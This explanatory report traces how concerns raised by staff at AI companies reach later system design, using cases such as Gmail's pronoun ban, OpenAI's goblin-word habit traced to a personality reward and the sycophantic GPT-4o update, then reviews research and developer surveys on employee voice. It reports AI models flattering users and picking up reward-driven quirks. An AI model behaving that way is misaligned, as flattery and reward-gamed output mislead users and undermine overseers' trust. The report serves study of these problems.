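# How concerns raised by staff inside AI companies affect later system design

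## How a staff concern can reach a later version of an AI system

In January 2018, a Google research scientist typed "I am meeting an investor next week" into Smart Compose, a Gmail feature then in testing that completes users' sentences. The software suggested the follow-up "Do you want to meet him?" The Smart Compose team tried several ways to work around the assumption that an investor is a man, but judged none good enough and blocked every suggestion containing a gendered pronoun.

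Gmail's product manager, Paul Lambert, gave this account to Reuters, and Global News ran the article as *Google blocks gendered pronouns like 'her' or 'him'*. Like the researcher, people who work on AI systems often use them before release and can see problems that outsiders cannot yet see. It is harder to find out whether noticing a problem makes any difference to the system.

A concern here is a statement by someone working on a system that its objective, behaviour or effect on users is wrong or risky. A bug report, by contrast, describes software failing to do what its makers intended. The researcher who objected to Smart Compose's suggestions was raising a concern, because the software was doing what its makers had trained it to do. It proposed likely next words based on billions of sentences, in which investors were mostly men. A test result is a measurement, and becomes a concern only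 when somebody argues that it is a reason to change something. A complaint about pay, hours or a manager is about the job, not the system, though one person may raise both.

Whether an employee can report a concern as a bug depends on what the company has said it intends. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes the Model Spec, a written statement of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that a clear public target helps people tell a bug from a feature. Once a company has written down that its models should not flatter users, for example, an employee can report flattery as a defect without first having to argue about what the model is for.

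### Six steps from noticing to a lasting change

A design change is a change to a system's training, instructions, tests, features or permitted uses. For a staff concern to lead to a lasting design change, someone has to notice the problem, raise it, and reach a person with authority over the system. The change must then be approved, built and kept in later versions. A concern can fail at any step, and these failures look alike from outside the company because the product stays the same.

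Staff can miss problems that users notice. In early March 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, began to investigate users' reports that its programming tool Claude Code had got worse. In an engineering post that April, Anthropic said that neither its staff's own use of the tool nor its internal tests had at first reproduced the problems. Employees use a product on their own tasks and in their own way, so they may never encounter a fault that mainly affects other people's work.

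A staff member can raise a concern simply by making a request to a colleague. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such request in unusual detail. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to look into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in the model's answers asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and of "gremlin" by 52%. The low stakes may explain why the company was willing to give a full account, but a more serious concern would have to go through much the same steps. The researcher probably risked nothing by asking. Raising other concerns is riskier, and how far the law protects the person who does so depends partly on the channel, meaning the route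 by which a concern reaches someone who can act on it, such as a chat message, a hotline or a regulator.

The colleague who hears a concern often has no power over the product. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) reports on interviews with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. One of them recalled a team that had product managers, engineers and designers but no product of its own, so its members had to find product teams to work with. The study also found that even where such teams had established review procedures, the products often did not change. Organisation theorists use the term "decoupling" for this gap between an organisation's stated policies and what it does.

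Someone with authority may also hear a concern and decide not to act on it. OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 even though some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, as the company acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times article, reports that executives put the release schedule ahead of two employees' worries about poorly monitored tests, but that OpenAI later withheld a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over security concerns its researchers had raised.

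A team can agree that a concern is valid and still not find the fix it wants. The Smart Compose team of about 15 engineers and designers accepted that the suggestion was a problem, but could not find a way to remove the bias while keeping gendered pronouns. It settled for a cruder remedy and banned those pronouns from suggestions. Lambert said that the ban affected fewer than 1% of the cases in which the feature would have proposed something. A year later, *Gmail Smart Compose* (2019), the team's technical paper, still listed an algorithmic remedy as something the team was exploring.

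A correction to one model can be lost in the next, because each new model comes out of a new round of training and someone has to apply the correction again. OpenAI eventually found that its models' references to goblins came from the training behind an optional "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT, and it retired that personality in March 2026. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and the references reappeared in that model.

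### Places where the design can change

Where a change is made largely determines how soon it reaches users, who has to agree to it and how long it lasts. The table lists changes from quickest to slowest. The times for system prompts, rollbacks and behaviour specifications come from dated cases. The others are rougher estimates because companies seldom publish how long such work takes. Job titles vary by company.

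| Place of change | Rough time before it takes effect | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Hours to days | Product team |
| Rollback to an earlier version | About a day | Staff who run the deployed model |
| Filters and product features | Days to months | Product team |
| Usage policy | Weeks | Policy and legal staff |
| Tests | Weeks, then at the next release | Evaluation and safety teams; senior managers decide whether a failure stops a release |
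| Behaviour specification | Weeks to months for the text, longer for the model | Staff from several departments together |
| Reward signals and training data | Months | Researchers who train the model |
| The next model | Several months to more than a year | Research leaders and executives |

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a deployed model receives before the user's first message. It can set the model's tone, the length of its answers, the tools it may use and the requests it should refuse, and a company can change it without retraining the model. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) describes it as product teams' main way to control a model. According to *Position is Power* (2025), the developer's instructions usually take precedence, followed by those of a business that builds the model into its own product, and then the user's. An employee of a business that rents a model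 can therefore change only that business's instructions.

In April 2025, OpenAI changed the system prompt as an emergency measure late on a Sunday, two days after it had finished releasing the faulty GPT-4o update. A prompt can be changed quickly, but testing can miss the harm a change does. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic instructed Claude Code to keep its replies short. According to InfoQ (2026), weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, and only broader tests afterwards revealed a 3% drop in quality. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

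A rollback replaces the current version of a model with an earlier one. OpenAI took around 24 hours to roll back the GPT-4o update because it wanted to keep the service stable during the switch. A rollback removes any improvements in the update along with the fault. It also requires an earlier version without the fault, so it can't address an employee's objection to something the system has always done.

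Filters block some of a model's outputs or some of the requests to it. The pronoun ban in Smart Compose is one example, and Google had already barred racial slurs, expletives and the names of business rivals from its predictive tools. The model may still favour "him" for investors, but users no longer see that suggestion. Companies build product features around a model, such as memory of earlier conversations or a choice of personalities, and withdrawing one can likewise remove a behaviour from view. When OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, GPT-5.4, the model then in use, mentioned goblins less often, even though it had not been retrained.

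When staff think a use of an AI system is dangerous, the company can forbid it in the usage policy, which states what customers may do with the product. Changing the policy takes little engineering, but the system can remain technically able to serve the forbidden use. The policy's effect depends on how well the company detects breaches.

A test gives the company information about a model before release but does not change the model itself. If failing the test stops the release, it is a launch-blocking test; otherwise, the company only records the result. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that its launch-blocking tests dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and that it had used tests for deception and hallucination (the invention of facts) more to track progress than to hold back a launch. An employee who persuades colleagues to write a new test may therefore have achieved little until someone also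 decides what happens when a model fails it.

A/B tests and expert spot checks, both done before release, also matter for staff concerns. In an A/B test, the company gives some users the new version and compares them with users of the old one on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers they prefer, and how much they use the product. In an expert spot check, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", experienced staff use the model at length and judge it. The A/B test measures what people like at the time, which may not be what serves them. The spot check produces opinions, so staff can raise concerns through it, but its findings are easy to discount next to numerical results.

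The behaviour specification looks like the most open of these places. Anyone at OpenAI can comment on the Model Spec or propose changes, and dozens of people have written parts of it. Staff from across the company's departments approve the final text. Anthropic calls its counterpart a constitution. The Model Spec can be revised fairly quickly. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) dates one version to 18 August 2026 and the next to 29 October, about ten weeks later. The October version added guidance on supporting human oversight and correction, and dropped most of the detailed rules on style.

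New wording does not retrain a model, however. OpenAI says that it usually writes the document zero to three months ahead of what its models do, and that training may lag behind. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that the company admitted its current models did not yet fully reflect the October revision. An employee can win an amendment months before any user notices a change, so a researcher who counts amendments as design changes in the product will overcount.

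A concern about what a system is trained to pursue is very often about its reward signals, which are the scores used in reinforcement learning, and how they are weighted. After a model has learned from a large body of text, its developers train it on examples of good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning, and then apply reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring method rates them, and the developers adjust the model to make the higher-rated kind more likely and the lower-rated kind less likely. OpenAI combines several reward signals, for instance for correctness, for safety and for whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's final behaviour.

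The effects of training rewards are hard to foresee. OpenAI had created a reward for the playful style of ChatGPT's Nerdy personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI later audited, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of their mentions of goblins. The habit also grew in answers written without the personality. OpenAI's explanation is that training rewarded the style, the model produced more of it, and developers then used some of the model's output as examples for further training. To undo this, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. Users see such a correction only when they receive a newly trained version. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year, or one every two to three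 months.

Some corrections have to wait for the next model, and they come too late for that model if its training has already begun. Employees who tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, immediately noticed its mentions of goblins, and the company added an instruction against them to the prompt. At the end of April 2026, more than five months after GPT-5.1's release, Codex still relied on that instruction, and OpenAI had published a short command that let any user delete it.

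### Judging whether a concern changed the design

A product change that follows an employee's objection is, on its own, weak evidence that the objection caused it, because companies change their products constantly and for many reasons. The case for influence is good when the concern came first, the change matches the concern, a record gives the concern as a reason, and enough is known to weigh other possible causes, such as public outcry, lawsuits, regulation and commercial interest.

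The timing and content of the Smart Compose change are consistent with a staff concern having led to it. The researcher saw the suggestion in January 2018, and Google told Mashable that the ban was already in place when the feature launched in May. The team removed gendered pronouns, which were the subject of the objection. *Gmail Smart Compose* reports that testing found bias linking gender to occupation (a "him" for the investor, a "her" for a nurse) and presents the removal as the response. That paper and Lambert's interviews all come from Google and date from after the event. No email or meeting note from early 2018 is public.

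Other possible causes are harder to rule out. Users could not have complained about the feature before they had it, but Google had reason to fear that they would. It had apologised in 2015 after its photo service labelled a Black couple as gorillas, and in 2016 it had altered its search suggestions after an antisemitic one came to light. Google also had a commercial motive, according to Global News, because a reputation for handling AI well helps it sell its cloud and advertising services. These pressures probably explain why the researcher's observation was accepted so easily. They do not explain how the team learned of this fault before launch, so it is fair to credit the researcher with the change, although the same remark would probably have had less effect at a company without similar embarrassments.

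In the goblin case, the retirement of the Nerdy personality cannot be credited to employees alone, because users' complaints prompted the first investigation and both users and staff noticed the later surge. The instruction in Codex was a smaller change but is a clearer example of staff influence. Employees noticed the habit while testing GPT-5.5, and the company says their observation prompted the fix.

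Changes to system prompts are the easiest to get, but they leave the fewest records. According to *Prompt Governance?* (2026), most developers keep their system prompts confidential and instruct many of their models not to reveal them. *Configuration, Not Conscience* relied on 407 prompts from 62 vendors that volunteers had collected from leaks and reconstructions. Anthropic does publish prompts, but its *System prompts* explains that for current models it gives one version of the core text, and that some chats, including those with web search turned on, use unpublished versions. An employee could persuade a product team to improve an instruction and leave no trace that an outsider could find.

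### Which cases become public

Public cases also overrepresent rejected concerns, because employees whose concerns are adopted have little reason to talk to a reporter, while rejections can lead to leaks, resignations and lawsuits. Suppose a company's employees raise 200 concerns in a year and managers adopt half of them. If 2% of the adopted concerns and 20% of the rejected ones become public, an outsider sees 2 adoptions and 20 rejections. Rejections then make up 91% of the public cases but only 50% of all cases.

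The distortion comes from the tenfold difference in publicity and remains even when the company's conduct changes a lot. If managers in the same invented company adopted 160 of the 200 concerns, the outsider would see, on average, about 3 adoptions and 8 rejections, and would still conclude that the company mostly ignores its staff.

Real coverage has the features that would produce such a skew. *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, a Daily Sabah article relaying an Axios report of November 2026, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with internal arguments over whether to deploy, or even continue training, the most capable systems. These disputes are still open, which gives the people involved a motive to talk. Companies' own accounts may well lean the other way, since companies choose which of their problems to write up and prefer those they have solved.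 Neither kind of source can show how often companies act on what their staff tell them, but a single well-documented case can still show at which of the six steps a concern stopped.

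## Theory and experiments on speaking up and being heard

Organisation researchers use the word "voice" for an employee's attempt to change something at work by speaking up. The term is broader than "concern" because it also covers suggestions, such as a waiter's idea for a better rota. Most of what researchers know about voice comes from restaurants, clinics, sales offices and university laboratories. None of the experiments on managers described below took place at an AI company, and they mostly measured what managers thought of an employee or an idea, not whether a product changed. They can still show why a concern might stall at a particular step, which public cases seldom do.

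### Three theories

The economist Albert Hirschman set out the oldest of the three theories in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or try to change it from within (voice). Loyalty, meaning attachment to the organisation, makes them put off leaving and so gives voice a chance to work. Managers have more reason to listen to someone who could credibly leave, but when leaving is easy, people can go instead of arguing for change, and those who care most about quality tend to go first.

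Both effects should be strong in an AI company, because its researchers can often find work at a rival. An objection from a researcher whom the company is afraid to lose should carry more weight than the same objection from a contractor. A wave of resignations over safety should leave fewer people to raise the next concern. Hirschman also described how an organisation can tame its dissenters when colleagues come to expect their objections, hear them out politely and carry on. A safety team that asks for more testing before every launch could end up being treated this way.

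Management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued in *Organizational Silence* (2000) that employees often say nothing about problems they know of because managers fear negative feedback and hold beliefs they rarely state, such as that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. Managers who think this way keep decisions to themselves and create few ways for employees to raise criticism. Employees compare experiences and conclude that speaking up is futile or dangerous. Once they share that conclusion, even those who have never been punished keep quiet. The theory predicts that an AI company where a few executives decide launches in private will record few concerns, even if the model has problems.

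The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them, and that these structures often interfere with daily work. Organisations respond by keeping the structures but letting the work proceed separately from them, which is known as decoupling. They also avoid close inspection, which would reveal the gap between the two. On this account, an AI company under public pressure would set up an ethics review and let staff use it, but continue launching products much as before. AI ethics workers interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues described something close to this.

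Organisational silence leaves few concerns on record, whereas decoupling can leave many on record and the product unchanged. If Hirschman is right, the outcome depends heavily on who is complaining and how easily they could leave. A company that reports how many concerns its staff raised therefore tells outsiders little unless it also reports what happened to the product. All three theories can also apply to the same company, with silence in one team and an ineffective review procedure in another.

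### Noticing a problem

In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020), Karen Boyd studied the first of the six steps, noticing. She looked at engineers' "ethical sensitivity", their propensity to notice, analyse and act on aspects of their work that affect society, and at whether documentation such as datasheets helps. A datasheet accompanies a dataset and explains why and how its creators collected it, what it contains and which uses they recommend.

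In *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (2021), Boyd gave 23 participants an unfamiliar dataset and a machine-learning problem to solve with it, and asked them to think aloud as they worked. Eleven also received a datasheet. People in both groups spotted ethical problems in the data, but those with the datasheet mentioned them earlier and more often.

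With so few participants, the result is suggestive at best. Participants risked nothing by speaking, because the researcher had asked to hear every thought, so the experiment tests whether people notice problems but reveals little about whether they would raise them with colleagues. Datasheets can also help only with problems that show in the data. A datasheet would not have shown OpenAI's staff that a reward for a playful style would also favour mentions of goblins.

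### Deciding whether to say it

Someone who notices a problem may self-censor because of how others might react, even without a threat or a rule against speaking. According to earlier research reviewed in *The Agency to Implement Voice* (Burris, McClean and colleagues, 2022), employees weigh whether it is safe to speak and whether speaking is likely to change anything, and tend to stay silent when they think the chance of success is too low. A company that never acts on what employees say can therefore silence them even if they aren't afraid to speak.

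*Power and Play* (Widder, Dabbish and colleagues, 2024) is the closest look at self-censorship among AI practitioners. The researchers recruited 16 people in four existing teams and asked what gives team members a "license to critique", the sense that they may raise an ethical objection. One team built AI-enabled hardware for observing and helping factory workers. Another, at the same multinational, reviewed the ethics of the company's products. A third developed algorithms at a media streaming company, and the fourth was a group of activists who campaigned about policing and prison technology.

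Each team played the card game *What Could Go Wrong?* for 90 minutes. A player draws a card naming an automated technology, such as autonomous food delivery. The others respond with cards naming a kind of user or an event, such as a blind user or a swarm of locusts, and the group discusses the harm that might follow. The researchers then interviewed all but one of the players individually and asked how the game compared with their teams' usual discussions of AI ethics.

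In the interviews, participants described holding back. A woman on the factory team had heard that she was too negative at work, and now voiced disagreement only about the things she felt most strongly about. A member of the streaming team found it hard to object to a new technology in large meetings while the chat filled with praise and thumbs-up symbols. Another participant would discuss privacy and fairness with her whole group, but would discuss job losses caused by AI with only some of its members. One player felt freer in the game because nothing said there would affect next month's pay.

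Managers' presence mattered to many, but not all, of the participants. The ethics reviewers were the only team that played with their manager, and they reported not filtering what they said. Their job was to find fault with products, which may explain why they felt able to speak in front of her. This small exception counts against the idea that hierarchy alone keeps people quiet.

Participants also learned which objections counted as "in scope". Discussions tended to turn quickly to faults that an engineer could measure and fix in the current product. When someone on the streaming company's side raised the climate impact of large language models in a big meeting, colleagues dismissed the concern because they had been told to use the models. Internal ethics tools narrowed discussion further because they contained set questions, for example about the use of protected demographic data.

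Widder and colleagues take this as a sign that written standards can make any concern they leave out look illegitimate. That complicates OpenAI's argument for a published specification, because an employee who thinks the company should not build the product at all has no clause to cite. Earlier research they discuss found that a fairness checklist could give individual advocates a justification for raising the issues on it, so a written standard may well encourage staff to raise the concerns it covers and discourage them from raising others.

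The game widened the conversation. One player told his colleagues for the first time that a robot he had worked on had killed its operator, although the team built physical systems and often discussed safety. But players spoke freely because the cases were invented. An ethics reviewer said that in earlier training exercises, participants became defensive as soon as discussion turned to their own projects. Widder and colleagues conclude that such games are unlikely to change products directly, though they may help people find allies they can turn to later.

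That conclusion rests on what participants said, because the researchers did not follow any product after the game or include a comparison group that held an ordinary meeting. The study is good evidence about the second step, raising a concern, but offers only informed expectations about the later steps.

Recent work on other industries suggests that colleagues, as well as managers, can discourage people from speaking up. Psych Safety's *Enviable Support* summarises 2026 studies on people whose ideas managers favour. Those who worried about being envied were more likely to keep things to themselves. Psychological safety, the belief that one can speak without being punished or humiliated, predicted how much people spoke up but not how much they withheld. So an employee may offer many suggestions and still withhold the most important one. The effect may be small, since the estimate was 0.35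 in the smallest study but 0.07 and 0.05 in others. All the data were self-reported.

*My manager endorsed my coworkers' voice* combined a preregistered experiment with a field study. Employees who saw a manager endorse a colleague's idea became more likely to speak up themselves, because they concluded that speaking up worked. Some also felt threatened and reacted with avoidance. On balance, this supports Morrison and Milliken's view that employees learn from what happens to others, and it implies that a company loses part of the benefit if it acts on a concern but tells nobody.

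In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) consider having independent reviewers check whether an AI company follows its own rules for managing severe risks. They suggest, citing earlier research, that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management. They also list self-censorship among the obstacles to such reviews, so a reviewer who hears no complaints in an interview can't conclude that there are none.

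### How managers respond

Researchers have paid less attention to the third step, reaching somebody with authority, than to the steps before and after it. In UT Austin's *Companies that quiet employee opinions alienate workers* (2009), the management researcher Ethan Burris points out that a manager on the edge of a unit's communication network depends on others for news of problems and may never receive important information.

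*The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) distinguishes challenging voice, which tries to change accepted policies or practices, from supportive voice, which defends them. The first of its three studies, summarised in the Institute for PR's *Upward Communication*, used data from store managers and their supervisors in 281 restaurants. People who spoke up in support of existing practice got better performance ratings, and people who challenged it got worse ones. On its own, this is weak evidence that challenging existing practice lowers ratings, since poor performers may complain more.

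The second study addressed that objection. Burris asked 45 business students and working professionals to play the manager and read about an employee who voiced either a challenge or support. The participants had no past dealings with the employee that could bias their judgement, but they still rated the challenger as less loyal, more threatening and worse at the job, and they were less willing to adopt the challenger's ideas.

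In the third study, Burris had 51 teams of four undergraduates make a supply decision for a small chain of bookshops. According to Nextgov's *The challenge for bosses* (2013), every member received facts that favoured one option, but one member also received facts showing that another option was better and was told to make his or her views known. The more often a member made challenging statements, the lower the leader rated that member and the less valuable the leader found the comments. In half of the teams, the informed member was introduced as having special expertise. Leaders in those teams valued that member's comments more, but the penalty for challenging them was no smaller.

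AI companies employ specialists partly so that they can object, but that last result suggests that a reputation for expertise will not by itself protect a researcher who keeps saying a model is unsafe. However, students in a laboratory experiment have known each other for only an hour, and their leader has never seen the expert proved right. A research director who has seen a colleague's warnings come true may well react differently.

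Other evidence points the opposite way. Burris and colleagues cite a 2010 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, in which employees who spoke up more received better subjective ratings, with a correlation of 0.59 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). The correlation with objective performance was only 0.09, too weak to distinguish from zero. Managers may notice more suggestions from people they already like, and general measures of speaking up count welcome ideas and objections together. This evidence is compatible with the earlier finding if managers like employees who contribute but dislike being contradicted. A concern about what a model is trained to pursue will usually be unwelcome, because somebody senior chose that objective.

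Burris's definition of supportive voice includes defending an existing policy, so a tester might avoid the penalty by citing the company's own behaviour specification when raising a concern. None of these studies tested this tactic, and an executive with a launch date to meet may still take the concern as a challenge.

*Managing to Stay in the Dark* (2014), by Nathanael Fast, Burris and Caroline Bartel, uses a field study and an experiment to examine why some managers are less open than others to employees' input. In the field study, managers who doubted their ability as managers asked for less input, and their employees spoke up less. In the experiment, the researchers made some participants feel less capable as managers. Those participants asked for less input, gave harsher evaluations of an employee who spoke up and were less willing to put the employee's idea into practice. Defensiveness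 about their competence explained the pattern.

The first study concerns the second step, since it shows employees going quiet. The experiment concerns the fourth step, approval. Its findings may not apply to managers of AI systems that nobody fully understands, because doubt about a model is different from doubt about oneself. A manager can feel secure and still be unsure what a training run will produce, and may then welcome a warning.

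Employees can reduce the penalty for challenging a leader by also helping that leader, according to two studies reported in NC State's *Employees Who Spot Problems Help the Bottom Line* (2025). In the first, the researchers surveyed 315 pairs of leaders and followers in China three times over six weeks. In the second, they asked 528 adults in the United States to imagine themselves as a corporate leader and randomly varied the description of an employee. In both, leaders felt threatened by employees who challenged them and gave them less power, except when the challenger also gave the leader a lot of practical help, for instance with a heavy workload.

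Neither study measured whether the leader acted on the objection. They offer only indirect evidence on the fourth step, by showing who gains the authority to influence later decisions. They suggest that specialised safety staff are at a disadvantage, because their work is mostly finding problems and they may have few chances to make a product manager's work easier.

Employees with a strong relationship to their manager apparently don't raise concerns more often or get a better hearing when they do. This finding comes from a study of "prohibitive voice", which means raising a risk or objecting to how something is done, described in Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships*. The researchers had expected a strong relationship to help with both.

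Rank has a stronger effect. Nextgov recounts a 1950s experiment with Navy bomber crews in which one man knew the correct answer to a problem. When the pilot knew it, 94% of the group accepted his answer, compared with 80% for the navigator and 63% for the gunner. A bomber crew has a steeper hierarchy than a software team, but a junior tester who has found a real fault is in a similar position to the gunner.

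### After the first answer

The fifth step is turning a manager's approval into a working change. Burris and colleagues studied this step in a survey of full-time employees in the United States, some of whom worked in information technology. They recruited people who had suggested a change to a boss or colleague within the past week and did not yet know the outcome. About two weeks later, they asked the listener what they had done about the idea and asked the speaker how much the listener had helped put it into practice. The final sample had 181 matched pairs of speakers and listeners. The listener was a boss in 87 pairs and a colleague in 94.

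Bosses whom the speaker rated as capable helped by devoting more resources to the idea, such as money, time and their own political capital, and ideas with more resources got further. Capable colleagues helped because they felt able to act on the idea themselves. Advice alone did not explain the result in either group.

This fits the goblin case, where the safety researcher's colleagues could check two more words without a budget or an executive's permission. Changing reward signals would need both, so the boss's willingness to spend money and use influence would matter more.

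The sample probably makes the average workplace look more responsive to staff than it is. Only 11% of the 1,670 people the researchers invited ended up in a matched pair, and those who had spoken to a boss gave an average implementation score of 4.2 out of 5. Nobody checked independently whether anything had changed. Two weeks is also too short for most changes to how a model is trained.

In a longer study, *The Voice Cultivation Process*, Satterstrom, Kerrissey and DiBenigno (2021) found that rejected ideas can still be adopted later. They observed a health-care team for 31 months and followed 208 ideas that members raised with people who had more power. Most were rejected on the spot, but 49 of the seemingly rejected ideas eventually went into practice because other team members remembered them and raised them again. That is between 24% and 47% of the rejected ideas, since "most" could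 mean anything from 105 to all 208.

The study covers the steps from raising an idea to carrying it out, and it shows a weakness in the experiments on managers. Burris's participants judged a proposal only once, so the experiments measured a first reaction, which in the team studied here was often not the final one. Few studies have followed ideas for as long as this one, and *Voice is not enough*, by Satterstrom, Vogus and colleagues, describes theory about the stage between speaking up and its results as "nascent".

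Revived ideas are also hard to trace because the record may name only the person who revived them, or nobody. Some ideas survived after the person who first raised them had stopped pressing for them or had left the team. This qualifies Hirschman's choice between exit (leaving) and voice (speaking up), since colleagues can continue to make an argument after the person who began it has left.

One clinical team is weak evidence about what will happen at AI companies, and none of these studies followed a change to see whether it lasted, which is the sixth step. A clinic's procedures stay in place long enough for people to return to them, whereas an AI company may replace a model within months. Frequent replacement also lets colleagues repeat an old objection each time a new model goes into training, if someone who remembers it still works there.

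## Surveys of developers on whether speaking up changed the product

Following ideas for years, as the health-care researchers did, is slow and expensive. Asking people whether speaking up made a difference is much quicker, but their answers are opinions about influence rather than a record of it. Three surveys of software developers come closest to asking whether speaking up changed the product. Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, asked how often raising an ethical issue had affected the product. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, asked engineers to describe a concern and what came of it. Miklian and Hoelscher (2025), in *A New Digital Divide?*, asked what developers would do if someone pressed them to build a feature that restricted people's freedom. All three surveys cover software in general, so only some respondents worked on AI.

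| Survey | Who answered | When | Question closest to influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olson and colleagues | 217 software practitioners from more than 100 companies, recruited through a website that pays participants | August 2024 and January 2025 | How often did sharing views with senior colleagues influence the final product? |
| Widder and colleagues | 115 software engineers who volunteered online or at a meetup; 21 also gave interviews | May to August 2022 | How, if at all, was the concern resolved? |
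| Miklian and Hoelscher | 421 developers in Silicon Valley and the wider Bay Area | Mid-2024 | What would you do under pressure to restrict freedoms? |

### How often raising an issue affected the product

Olson and colleagues defined an ethical concern as any practice, decision or feature that could harm users or society. Of their 217 respondents, 123 (57%) said their employer's software had ethical issues to some degree, and only those 123 saw the questions about speaking up.

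A quarter of respondents (30 of 121) said they could rarely or never intervene when they noticed an issue. About a fifth (23 of 122) rarely or never gave their views to senior colleagues, and 75 of 123 felt their employer valued their opinions. Asked how often sharing their views influenced the final product, 24 of 116 people (21%) answered "Rarely" and 7 (6%) answered "Never". The other 85 (73%) chose a more frequent answer.

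This is more hopeful than the evidence from leaks and resignations, but it does not mean that companies acted on 73% of concerns, because the question was about each person's experience. Suppose one developer raises a single concern and gets the change, while another raises 20 and gets two changes. The first can truthfully answer "always" and the second "rarely". Half of the respondents would then report constant influence, although the company acted on only 3 of 21 concerns (14%). Respondents also decided for themselves what counted as influence, which could be anything from a cancelled feature to a reworded warning.

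Asking only people who reported ethical issues may have made companies look less responsive than they are. Staff at a company that promptly fixes whatever they object to may have no ethical issues left to report, and so would never have reached the question. The 94 people who skipped it probably included some of these staff, along with others who had not noticed a problem.

People who shared their views more often also reported more influence, with a correlation of 0.585. Olson and colleagues see a possible feedback loop in which people stop speaking up when managers ignore them, which fits the earlier research on futility. The same pattern could also come from a general liking for one's employer, or from seniority, since senior staff have more chances to speak and more power to get their way.

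Black and South Asian respondents reported influencing the product more often than White respondents did. Women shared their views with senior colleagues more often than men did and were more likely to feel valued, but the researchers found no significant gender difference in influence on the product. Answers also varied with nationality, country of residence and years of experience.

Geography may explain much of this. In the second round of recruitment, the researchers sought out women, people of colour and people from the Global South (the poorer regions of the world). The two largest groups were White men from the Global North and Black women from the Global South. Of the 83 Black respondents, 68 lived in the Global South, and 70 of the 72 White respondents lived in the Global North, so the survey cannot separate the effects of race and country. But women in the Global South reported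 more influence than women in the Global North, which suggests that country matters.

Olson and colleagues offer a cultural explanation. For the 72 South African practitioners in their sample, they point to *ubuntu*, a philosophy of shared moral responsibility, and to a style of corporate governance that takes employees' interests into account. The survey tested neither idea, and people in different countries may use the answer scale differently. The result for South Asian respondents is weaker still, because only nine took part. Most leading AI companies are in the United States, so the less favourable answers from the Global North are probably a better guide to them than the overall 73%.

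Respondents also reported that commercial pressure interfered with attention to ethical issues. Of the 22 whose teams put release deadlines first, 14 said that this interfered, as did 14 of the 25 whose teams put investors' expectations first. These groups are small, but their answers agree with what engineers told Widder and colleagues.

### What engineers did about their concerns

The two surveys covered rather different concerns. Widder and colleagues let respondents decide what counted as an ethical concern. Military uses came up most often, with 17 people, followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). Only three people mentioned job losses. Olson and colleagues gave respondents a list of issues drawn from users' complaints in app reviews, and military work was not on it. When those respondents described issues in their own words, privacy was the most common subject,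 followed by accessibility for disabled people.

The breadth of a concern affected whether it led to a change. One engineer noticed an error in a safety simulation for construction cranes, and his colleagues welcomed the report, investigated and traced the error to faulty data entry. He had less success with a feature that rounded off map coordinates and could have wrongly denied people flood insurance. He suggested adding "maybe" as a third answer for properties on a boundary. The client said she did not care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned. Another interviewee objected to his company's whole business, payday lending, but saw no point in saying so because he would have been asking the founders to close the firm.

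Some engineers had more success by arguing from the company's interests. One researcher worried that a face identification system would lead to biased results and surveillance. He told managers that the team was short of staff and persuaded them to switch to the easier task of checking whether two pictures showed the same person. Anyone who read only his stated reason would attribute the design change to a lack of resources rather than an ethical concern.

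Others refused the work, asked for a different project or threatened to leave. An engineer on hospital software told his manager to discipline or fire him, because he would not put patients at risk with a rushed update. Management then reconsidered whether the update was necessary. A few quietly sabotaged the work. One deliberately wrote a poor version of a tool for getting past spam filters, which changed the product without the concern reaching anyone with authority.

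Widder and colleagues asked all their respondents how their concerns had ended but did not report how many had ended well. Such a count would be weak evidence about software companies in general, because the researchers recruited people who had concerns to describe, and those with a bad experience may have been more eager to take part. The study is more useful for understanding how concerns succeed or fail than for estimating how often they do.

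Money was one of the main limits on whether people acted on their concerns. Engineers with savings or no dependants found it easier to act, and one had just received a life insurance payment after his father's death and no longer needed his salary. An interviewee explained that Indian engineers on H-1B visas who lose their jobs must quickly find another employer or leave the United States. Consultants had to keep clients happy to win future contracts. Having a hostile manager discouraged some people from objecting, but so did having a friendly one. One interviewee found it easier to challenge his manager because they worked remotely and were not close.

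An engineer's private circumstances therefore help explain which concerns a company hears. For example, if two people notice the same fault, the one with savings may be the only one to report it.

### What the 74% in the Oslo survey refers to

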